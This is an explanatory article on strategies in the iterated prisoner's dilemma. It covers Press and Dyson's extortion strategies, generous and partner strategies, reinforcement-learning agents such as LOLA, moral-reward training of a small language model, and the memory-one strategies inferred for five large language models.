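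Press and Dyson's example of an extortion strategy is a memory-one strategy. Such a strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and four probabilities of cooperating in later rounds, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 (50%) |
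| Only the extorter defected | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson assume an endless match and compare average points per round, so the opening move makes no difference. Whatever the opponent does, the two averages satisfy

own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

The 1 is P, the payoff for mutual defection, so the extorter's gain above that payoff is always three times the opponent's. In general, (own score − P) = χ × (opponent's score − P), where χ is the extortion factor. Such strategies exist for every χ from 1 upwards.

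Press and Dyson proved this by making the determinant of a certain matrix zero, so they named the whole family of strategies that enforce a linear relation between the scores "zero-determinant". A simpler proof, which Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, set out, comes down to counting. In a long match, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. It switches to defecting after 2/13 of the rounds of mutual cooperation and after half of the rounds in which the opponent exploits it. It switches to cooperating after 7/26 of the rounds in which it exploits the opponent, and never after mutual defection. Setting the two totals equal and multiplying by 26 gives

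In a match between an extorter and an opponent, the numbers of rounds with each outcome satisfy 4 × (mutual cooperation) + 13 × (the opponent exploits the extorter) = 7 × (the extorter exploits the opponent).

The extortion relation follows from the payoffs. Compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation gains each player 2 points per round. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gains 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Three times the opponent's total gain minus the extorter's total gain equals the left side of the equation minus the right side, which is zero. The opponent can change how many rounds of each kind occur, but this difference stays zero.

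A longer memory doesn't help either. Press and Dyson prove that against any memory-one player, a strategy that uses more past rounds earns the same as some memory-one strategy would.

Tit for tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1, which keeps the two averages equal. Other members fix the opponent's average. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table gives any opponent exactly 2 points a round. No player can fix its own average in this way.

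### Why the best reply is to cooperate

An opponent who always cooperates never exploits the extorter, so the balance requires the extorter to exploit the opponent in 4 rounds for every 7 rounds of mutual cooperation. Over those 11 rounds, the opponent earns 21 points, or 1.91 a round, and the extorter earns 41, or 3.73 a round.

The opponent earns less by defecting than by always cooperating. For every 7 rounds in which it exploits the extorter, the extorter exploits it in 13, so it earns 35 points over 20 rounds, an average of 1.75. Rounds of mutual defection earn it 1 point each. Any strategy's average score against the extorter is a mix of these two averages and the 1.91 from always cooperating, so no strategy earns more than 1.91.

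The next table shows the long-run averages for some familiar strategies. The generous version of tit for tat forgives one defection in three.

| Opponent's strategy | Opponent's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

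All of these strategies except always defect are nice in a match without errors, so how easily a player can be extorted depends on how it responds to the extorter's defections, not just on whether it is nice. Tit for tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal, and the extortion relation allows equal averages only when both are 1. If the match starts with mutual cooperation, both players defect permanently after about nine rounds on average.

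The extorter can also demand too much, because raising χ reduces the opponent's incentive to cooperate. As χ rises, the extorter's average score against a full cooperator approaches 4.33, while the cooperator's falls towards 1, the score it would get by always defecting. By cooperating fully instead of always defecting, the opponent gains 0.91 points a round at χ = 3 and 0.59 at χ = 5.

Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score, without considering why the extorter played as it did. They set χ at 5 and tried ten versions of the opponent, which differed in which changes were easiest to make. In all ten, the extorter ended up earning its maximum of 3.94 points and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but none of their many other trials got stuck before reaching this outcome.

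### Refusing to pay

An opponent who defects forever gives up 0.91 points a round and lowers the extorter's score by 2.73. The extorter always loses χ times as much as the opponent, so refusal can be an effective threat. But refusing makes sense only if the extorter might respond by lowering its demand.

Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An opponent who realizes that the extorter can change its strategy has a reason to hold out for a better division. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", holding out achieves nothing. The advantage therefore goes to whichever player can commit first, which may be the victim. Tit for tat and grim trigger automatically refuse an unequal division, so an extorter who knows that it faces one of them would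 do better to cooperate and earn 3 points a round.

People often refuse to cooperate fully with an extorter. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extorters outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners did. People held back cooperation from extorters out of concern for fairness, even though this lowered their own earnings.

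*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortion earned more than generosity when matches were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players earned a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. A person may accept a loss to punish another person's greed or change that person's mind, but has much less reason to do so against a program that will play the same way regardless.

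### Extorters among their own kind

Extorters also score poorly against each other. Each one's gain above the mutual defection payoff would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so each averages 1 point. In a large population of extorters, a newcomer who always cooperates averages 1.91, nearly twice what the extorters earn from one another.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied more successful strategies and new strategies occasionally appeared. At the payoffs used, extorters did well only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, they mainly helped other strategies succeed. For example, win-stay, lose-shift has trouble entering a population that always defects, because it averages only half a point against a defector. Extorters do exactly as well as defectors against defectors and against each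 other, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift then takes over, because it earns 1.45 points against extorters, while they earn 1 against each other.

Extortion can last if the two players come from separate populations, so that extorters never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating. The slower hosts did not adapt, so they ended up with more than 90 percent of the joint gains. An extorter facing full cooperators could earn 5 points a round instead of 3.73 by defecting in every round, but this would remove the opponents' reason to cooperate.

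### Generosity in evolution

A zero-determinant strategy can also be generous, by taking the larger share of any loss instead of any gain. One example from the Stanford Encyclopedia cooperates with probabilities 1, 9/16, 1/2 and 1/8 after the four outcomes, which enforces

own score − 3 = 2 × (opponent's score − 3).

If the opponent always cooperates, both players average 3 points. If the opponent's play lowers its own average below 3, the generous player's average falls twice as far below 3. This strategy never defects after mutual cooperation, so it is nice as long as it also opens with cooperation. It still punishes defection, since a player who always defects against it averages 1.89 points instead of 3. The table shows what this strategy and the extorter with χ = 3 earn.

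| Points per round | Against an extorter | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous player | 1.4 | 3 |

The extorter beats the generous strategy by 2.2 points to 1.4, but against either type of opponent, a player earns more by being generous than by extorting. In a large population, generous players therefore do better in any mixture of the two. Group size matters because players don't play themselves. If everyone plays everyone else, generous players outscore extorters in every mixed group of five or more, but never in a group of two or three.

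Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that this pattern is general. In any population of more than two players, evolution can favour replacing an extortion strategy with a suitable generous one. When scores only weakly influence which strategies spread, some generous strategies also resist replacement by every other strategy, including those with longer memories. They must not be too generous, which in a large population means losing at most about twice as much as their opponent for any departure from mutual cooperation.

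Stewart and Plotkin then let populations evolve among all memory-one strategies. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as expected by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well, although some strategies can displace it.

In an earlier tournament of 19 strategies by Stewart and Plotkin, winning more matches also did not necessarily mean scoring more points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a generous strategy had the highest total score although it won the fourth-fewest matches. An extortion strategy won the second-most matches and had the second-lowest score.

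### Partners and rivals

These results suggest classifying strategies by their aims. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can gain by defecting. A rival strategy never lets an opponent outscore it. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes most well-known strategies as one or the other. Researchers have since looked for language models that play partner strategies.

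In the ordinary game, where the match may end after any round, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. With the usual payoffs, the difference between two players' scores is 5 points times the difference in how often they cooperated, so a rival must never cooperate more often than its opponent. If it cooperates in the first round and the opponent defects then and ever after, it falls 5 points behind and can never catch up. A rival can therefore never be the first to cooperate, and two rivals defect against each other forever. A partner has to cooperate with its copy from the start, so it can never be the first to defect.

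Tit for tat is a partner at δ = 0.9, but suspicious tit for tat is a rival, even though the two respond to every move identically. Suspicious tit for tat is a rival because it opens with a defection and then cooperates only after its opponent has cooperated. Always defect is also a rival, as is an extorter that opens with a defection. Always cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival, since any defector can outscore it and earn more than it would by cooperating.

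### A nice strategy that never loses

Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, appear to contradict this. They call a memory-one strategy invincible if no opponent can get a higher average payoff than it does, and they prove that some invincible strategies are nice.

1. It never cooperates after mutual defection. Otherwise a player who always defects could exploit it again and again.
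2. After being exploited, it has some chance of defecting. Otherwise it could go on cooperating with a defector forever.
3. Its probabilities of cooperating after being exploited and after exploiting the opponent add up to at most 1. In other words, it is at least as quick to stop being exploited as it is to stop exploiting.

Every extortion strategy meets these conditions. In the example with χ = 3, the two probabilities in the third condition are 1/2 and 7/26, which add up to about 0.77. None of the conditions restricts the opening move or what a player does after mutual cooperation, so strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger can cooperate in both cases and still be invincible. Generous tit for tat fails the first condition because it sometimes cooperates after mutual defection.

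Every point counts in the proof that no strategy is both partner and rival, while Wang and Lin count only the long-run average score per round in an endless match. Tit for tat loses to always defect by 5 points in total, which is 0.5 points per round over 10 rounds, 0.005 over 1,000 rounds, and zero in the limit. Under their definition, even a large loss doesn't matter if it happens only once. A strategy that keeps cooperating with probability 0.9 after being exploited can be invincible, although on average it would cooperate ten times with a permanent defector and finish 50 points behind.

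Wang and Lin make the same comparison. They cite a result by Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund that, in the game with δ below 1, a memory-one rival must defect in the first round and after mutual defection. The first-round requirement disappears only when a single round no longer affects the payoff.

Errors bring the problem back even in an endless match, because the losses recur. If tit for tat cooperates by mistake in 1 percent of rounds against always defect, it keeps falling behind by about 0.05 points a round. So tit for tat and grim trigger combine the two aims only when nobody makes mistakes. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember the last three rounds. A tiny fraction of them are both partners and rivals when the future is not discounted. One of these, CAPRI, is simple enough to describe in words. In simulations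 it prevailed over other strategies under a wide range of conditions.

In a match that may end, niceness is a mistake for a player who cares only about finishing ahead of one opponent, because an opponent who always defects takes a lead that a nice player can never make up. If total points matter, tit for tat earns only 1 point less against that opponent than it would by defecting throughout. But when two rivals both insist on never losing, each earns 20 points less at δ = 0.9 than two nice players would.

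## Agents that learn the game by training

People wrote most of the strategies described so far. A program can also find its own strategy through reinforcement learning, by playing the game many times and adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing moves) to increase its reward. Such a program can become nice without being told to. Whether it does depends on what its reward measures and which opponents it meets in training.

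### Why independent learners defect

The simplest method trains two agents at once and has each treat the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. These independent, or naive, learners usually learn to defect against each other, even when matches are long enough for mutual tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium.

A rough calculation with the usual payoffs shows why. Suppose a learner still chooses its moves by tossing a coin, and its partner cooperates about half the time. The learner earns 1.5 points on average in a round when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so cooperating earns it 1.5 points less in that round. It can recover those points only if cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. Each extra cooperation by the partner is worth 3 points to a learner that cooperates in that round and 4 to one that defects, or 3.5 on average. Even if another round is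 practically certain, the partner would have to be at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection to make up the loss.

If the partner's two probabilities start as random numbers between 0 and 1, only one partner in six responds strongly enough to give the learner a reason to cooperate. The learner therefore usually shifts towards defection, and so does its partner. Soon each defects almost regardless of what the other does, so the best reply for both is to defect.

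In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained two independent learners under conditions that were unusually favourable to cooperation. Matches had only a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, and they began as if both players had just cooperated. The learners could have learned tit for tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. They cooperated reliably only when the temptation payoff was so low that cooperating was the better move even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

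Cooperation does better in evolutionary models because a few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors sometimes meet each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this argument doesn't apply to a pair of learners. A learner that tries tit for tat while the other defects loses points.

### LOLA: learning that looks one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped the assumption that the opponent stays fixed. In their method, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its own policy will affect what the other agent learns next.

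"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) trains agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma using memory-one strategies, so five probabilities describe each policy. θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest, with θ₂ held constant. A LOLA agent instead accounts for the other agent's next learning step when it updates θ₁.

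1. It calculates the step that a naive opponent would take next, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). Here ∇₂ is the slope with respect to the opponent's policy, and η sets the size of the step.
2. It estimates its own reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is about V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
3. It changes θ₁ to raise this estimate, taking into account that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁.

The result is the naive update plus the extra term η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂. Here ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much the agent can redirect the opponent's learning by changing its own policy.

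The earlier calculation suggests why this leads to tit for tat. The coin-tossing player's incentive to cooperate was 3.5 times its partner's responsiveness, minus 1.5 points, where responsiveness is the partner's probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after a defection. A naive partner has no reason to increase this incentive by becoming more responsive, because it takes the other player's policy as given. A LOLA agent does have a reason, because it gains if the other player learns to cooperate. A player that is as responsive as possible always cooperates after a cooperation and always defects after a defection, as tit for tat does.

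Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows the average score per round of the learner named at the start of each row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA scores higher than naive learning against either kind of learner, and two LOLA learners score highest of all. The choice between these two learning rules is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, although the game the agents are learning is one. An agent that anticipated a LOLA step instead of a naive one scored −1.17 against a LOLA learner, slightly worse than a LOLA learner scores against the same opponent.

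In most runs, a pair of LOLA agents learned to open with cooperation and then copy each other's last move, so they were nice, meaning that neither defected first. A LOLA agent facing a naive learner is closer to an extorter. It earns 0.72 points a round more than it would under mutual defection, while the naive learner earns 0.46 more.

These agents could read each other's policies exactly, which opponents can rarely do. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, but only about 60 percent when they had to estimate the other's policy from its moves.

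LOLA also assumes that the other agent learns naively, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt to the other's shaping.

### Agents built to be nice

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their agents to be nice, retaliatory and forgiving, rather than relying on reciprocity to emerge. The agents play games where cooperation takes a long sequence of actions, such as walking past the other player's coins. Before meeting any partner, they learn a cooperative policy from training two copies that each receive the sum of both players' rewards, and a defecting policy from training two copies that each receive only their own rewards.

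The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's actions, it simulates the rest of the game to estimate how much the partner gained compared with cooperating, and adds the gain to a running total. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

The table shows average scores in the coin-collecting game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich invented.

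| Strategy | Against its own copy | Against a defector | What a cooperator earns from it | What a defector earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent earned nearly as much with its own copy as full cooperators did with each other. It lost some points to defectors, but a partner could earn twice as much by cooperating with it as by defecting. When they paired it with an untrained selfish learner, the learner came to cooperate too. Similar learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or a defector learned to take every coin.

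Grim trigger did no better than constant defection, even against itself. This version defected permanently once its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. In a grid there are often several equally good ways to walk to a coin, so it soon mistook a harmless step for a defection. Grim trigger is nice by definition in a simple matrix game, but in a richer game a nice agent must also be able to recognize a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent looks at what the partner gained rather than the action itself, so it can ignore differences that don't matter.

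Foerster and colleagues objected that the reciprocity in these agents comes from hand-written rules, which limits how widely they apply. The objection is fair, but LOLA is also limited, because it needs a model of how its partner learns and enough time for the partner to learn something. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents can play a single game with a stranger.

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes agents for games in which the other player's moves are hidden. Each agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward stays above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both players cooperated and what it would earn if it cooperated while the other player defected.

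They tried this in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they grow as they swim across, and the other agent can then catch them for 3. The agents cooperated with partners that left the young fish alone and soon stopped cooperating with those that didn't.

The threshold has to allow for bad luck, which a partner can exploit. In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer set it 5 percent below the cooperative reward. With the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, that would be 2.85 points a round. A partner who defected in slightly under one round in twenty would never trigger punishment, and would average about 3.1 points a round instead of 3.

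Judging by results also takes time. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so both do best by gently returning the ball. Their reward-watching agent did about as well there as the earlier agent. They then replaced the 2-point penalty with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same on average. In matches of 1,000 steps, a partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting against the reward-watching agent than by cooperating with it. Partners of the earlier agent, which estimates expected gains, still did better by cooperating.

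An agent that observes only its rewards can also defect first, because it cannot tell a run of bad luck from a defecting partner. It avoids defecting first only with partners who bring it good results.

### Working out the opponent during the match

LOLA and the agents built by Lerer and Peysakhovich are now mainly of historical interest. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides LOLA's successors into two groups. Some still calculate the opponent's next update, including a 2025 method for language models by Piche and colleagues. In the others, a slow learner plays against a fast one while the fast one updates many times, and discovers by trial and error how to influence it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the second approach to language models and examines how shaping can be used both to exploit an opponent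 and to steer both players towards a better joint outcome.

Weis and colleagues wanted to avoid assumptions about how the opponent learns and a fixed division into fast and slow learners. Their agents were small neural networks that received the whole history of the current match as input. Such a network can adapt to its opponent during a match without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Each agent played half of its training matches against another learner and half against memory-one strategies with random probabilities. It received no indication of which kind of opponent it was facing.

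The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. They ended in mutual defection when they received a description of their opponent at the start, and also when they trained only against each other. Weis and colleagues then ran the process in separate stages to find out why training against a mixture of opponents worked.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its opponent within a match and move to the best reply.
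2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because it could make lopsided cooperation the frozen agent's best reply.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, at first only within a match and then through lasting changes to its weights.

Two of Press and Dyson's extorters would defect against each other forever, because neither can change its rule. Learning agents can escape this, since each still adapts to the other and the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate. This also explains why the agents that knew their opponent from the start failed. They did not need to adapt during a match, so other learners had no adaptation to exploit.

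The third stage was unreliable with one of the two algorithms, a standard method called advantage actor-critic. Agents trained with it moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection.

The matches also lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as a good approximation to an endless game for networks this small. An agent that could keep track of the rounds would have the usual reason to defect near the end, so the result may depend partly on the agents' limitations.

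The cooperation also doesn't show that the agents were nice, in the sense of never defecting first. Partway through training, they opened matches by trying to extort other learners and cooperated only later. They also defected heavily once they identified an opponent that didn't reciprocate. Their training rewarded the best reply to every opponent, and the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect first.

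### Strategies trained for tournaments

An agent is right to treat its opponents as fixed when their strategies don't change. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 fixed opponents from the Axelrod-Python library, and the best of the trained strategies learned never to defect first.

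The researchers started from several general designs, including small neural networks and machines with a few internal states. The most successful was a lookup table that gives a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves.

An evolutionary algorithm filled in the table. In each of 500 generations, it scored a population of 40 candidates against the library, kept the best ten, and produced new candidates by combining and randomly altering them. For a version of the table that gives probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves, Harper and colleagues used a particle swarm algorithm, another way to search for good settings.

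They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Each match lasted 200 rounds, but the strategies did not know the length. Trained strategies took the top eleven places. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.955 points a round, and tit for tat never won. The best human-designed strategy, which Au and Nau had written for games with noise, averaged 2.857.

Harper and colleagues examined the top three strategies round by round and found that they cooperated until their opponent defected, then retaliated quickly. They also did better than tit for tat at exploiting opponents that had defected. One of the trained strategies in the top ten remembers only the previous round, so its rule is easy to read.

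| Previous round | Probability that the trained strategy cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 52% |
| Only the trained strategy defected | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

This strategy never defects after mutual cooperation, and it forgives about half of all defections. But if it retaliates and the opponent cooperates in that round, it keeps defecting until the opponent defects again. An opponent that defects once and then always cooperates therefore has nearly an even chance of earning nothing for the rest of the match. A nice strategy can thus severely exploit opponents that defect first and then do not retaliate.

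The strategies with the most points won few matches. The lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while always defect outscored about 162 but did not reach the top fifteen by points.

Training produced nice strategies here partly because of the opponents. Harper and colleagues note that several strategies in the library retaliate harshly, which may also be why none of the trained strategies became extorters. The objective also mattered, because when they rewarded strategies for taking over a population instead of for their average score, they got strategies with handshakes, which cannot be nice. In the later tournaments by Glynatsi and colleagues, which used other selections from the same library, some winners defected first.

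The trained strategies' performance also depended on the conditions they were trained in. When Harper and colleagues added noise by reversing 5 percent of all moves, Au and Nau's strategy came first, followed by two strategies trained with noise. The lookup table that had won without noise finished outside the top fifteen.

### A penalty for defecting on a cooperator

A designer can reward good behaviour directly instead of hoping that the game will reward it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They wanted to state a moral value explicitly in the reward, whereas most language model training infers values from people's ratings of the model's answers.

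The prompt gave the model a table of payoffs and the moves from the previous round, and the model had to answer "action1" or "action2". The prompt never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not simply reproduce text about the game from its pretraining data. The model played against either tit for tat or another copy of itself that was also being trained. Defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points, and the other payoffs were standard.

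Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the model's own points, both players' points added together, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and the model's own points minus that penalty. The next table shows the fourth reward for each move the model can make.

| Other player's previous move | Model's move | Reward if the other player cooperates now | Reward if the other player defects now |
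|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 1 | −2 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defected | Defect | 4 | 1 |

The model now does better by cooperating after the other player cooperates and by defecting after the other player defects. A model that maximizes only its payoff in the current round should therefore copy the other player's last move, as tit for tat does.

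The model that received only the penalty learned to almost never defect on a cooperator. It also came to prefer cooperation generally, although the penalty permits any response to a defection. The model trained on both players' points also cooperated. The model trained on the combined reward avoided defecting on a cooperator, but across five runs it cooperated and defected about equally often. A player that copies its opponent would be expected to do this, since two such players can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

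The model trained only on its own points learned to defect, even against tit for tat. At the payoffs used, always defecting is the best reply to tit for tat only if δ is at most 1/3, although Tennant and colleagues call this outcome a classic equilibrium. Over five rounds against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 15 points and constant defection earns 8. The model probably learned to defect because the reward for each move counted only that round's points, and so left out the later gains from tit for tat's cooperation in return. If so, the experiment compares a moral reward with a selfish reward that ignores later rounds, and a selfish reward that counted them might have needed less correction.

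Tennant and colleagues also trained a model for 500 episodes with its own points as the reward, then for another 500 with a moral reward. The model played less selfishly during the second period, and in later tests it behaved much like the models that had received only the moral reward.

### A different rule from niceness

The penalty is similar but not identical to a ban on defecting first. Grim trigger never defects first, but it would repeatedly break Tennant and colleagues' rule. Suppose its opponent defects in round 5 and cooperates from round 6 onwards. Grim trigger can defect in round 6 without penalty, because the opponent has just defected. From round 7 onwards, it would lose 3 points every round for defecting against a player who has just cooperated.

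Suspicious tit for tat, by contrast, is not nice, but its opening defection comes before any cooperation it could betray, and its later defections only answer the opponent's. Two suspicious players would defect forever without incurring a penalty.

| Strategy | Never defects first | Never defects on a player who has just cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | Yes |
| Tit for tat | Yes | Yes |
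| Suspicious tit for tat | No | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Yes | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | No |
| Harper and colleagues' one-round strategy | Yes | No |
| Always defect | No | No |

A player who cooperates in round 1 and obeys the penalty rule is always nice, because any later first defection would follow mutual cooperation and so break the rule. Tennant and colleagues' training did not cover the opening move, because every episode began with a randomly chosen previous round.

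Unlike niceness, the penalty rule also limits retaliation. If a player defects once and then cooperates, a model that obeys the rule can punish that player only once. Like tit for tat, such a model therefore needs a longer future than grim trigger does to deter a first defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents would also break the rule, since they continue a punishment for its full length whatever the partner does.

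The penalty is practical for a designer because a program needs only one previous move to check whether it applies, without the payoffs or a record of the whole match.

### Does the training carry over?

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-player games with new labels for the moves. The model trained with the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator, and it mostly defected after a defection. The model trained on both players' points nearly always cooperated, even in a game where defecting would have raised their combined total. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to work out what benefits both players.

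Other tests suggest that the models had learned something about the labels as well as the rule. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the models did not adjust properly. The models also tended to repeat their trained pattern of choices in unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the moral rule generalizes, and that the method rewards the model's answer regardless of its reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) offers an alternative to rewards but does not answer the objection about similar games. It calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move one after the other, then trains GPT-4o to imitate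 them.

*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to much less similar situations. A language model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Training on reciprocity between two players did not carry over, which seriously limits the use of the prisoner's dilemma for teaching a model general good conduct.

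Agents can also apply lessons from the game where they shouldn't. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a series of games, beginning with three-round prisoner's dilemmas. They didn't change the models' weights, but after each stage they had another model summarize the strategic lessons and added the summary to the players' next prompts. The last stage was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other.

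Groups that had gone through the whole series earned 27 percent less in this last game than groups that played it without preparation. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to "learned pessimism". The players had read that cooperation fails in short games, and some decided to defect from the first round of a longer game where cooperation could have worked. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the groups earned 63 percent more than those that had read the lessons.

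## Language models playing the repeated game

A language model can also play the game without special training. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt, and the model answers with a move. The text these models learned from includes decades of advice to play tit for tat, and their developers then trained them to be helpful to users. When a model never defects first, its moves alone therefore rarely show whether it reasoned that this strategy scores well, repeated advice from its training text, or was simply as agreeable as it is in other settings.

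### Fifty answers to each of five questions

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do in every situation that a memory-one strategy has to cover, rather than watching them play matches and describing what happens, as most experimenters do. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Newer models have since superseded all five.

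The prompt labelled the moves L and R and never mentioned cooperation, defection or prisoners. It stated that the model would interact with another agent over several rounds and that its final reward was its total points, and it included the usual payoffs. It then described the previous round (for example, that the model had chosen L and the other agent R) and asked for a single letter without an explanation. Pal and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times and used the share of cooperative answers as the model's probability of cooperating. The table shows the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

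| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the other agent defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| Closest known strategy | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit for tat |

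Four of the five models always opened with cooperation, and all five always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Four of the inferred strategies are therefore nice, and Gemini's would be too if it always opened with cooperation. The models differ in how they respond to a defection, but two nice models never defect against each other.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, is the same as tit for tat except that it cooperates after both players have defected. It still retaliates when only the other player defects, so if one of two Forgivers defects by accident, they take turns defecting endlessly, as two tit-for-tat players would.

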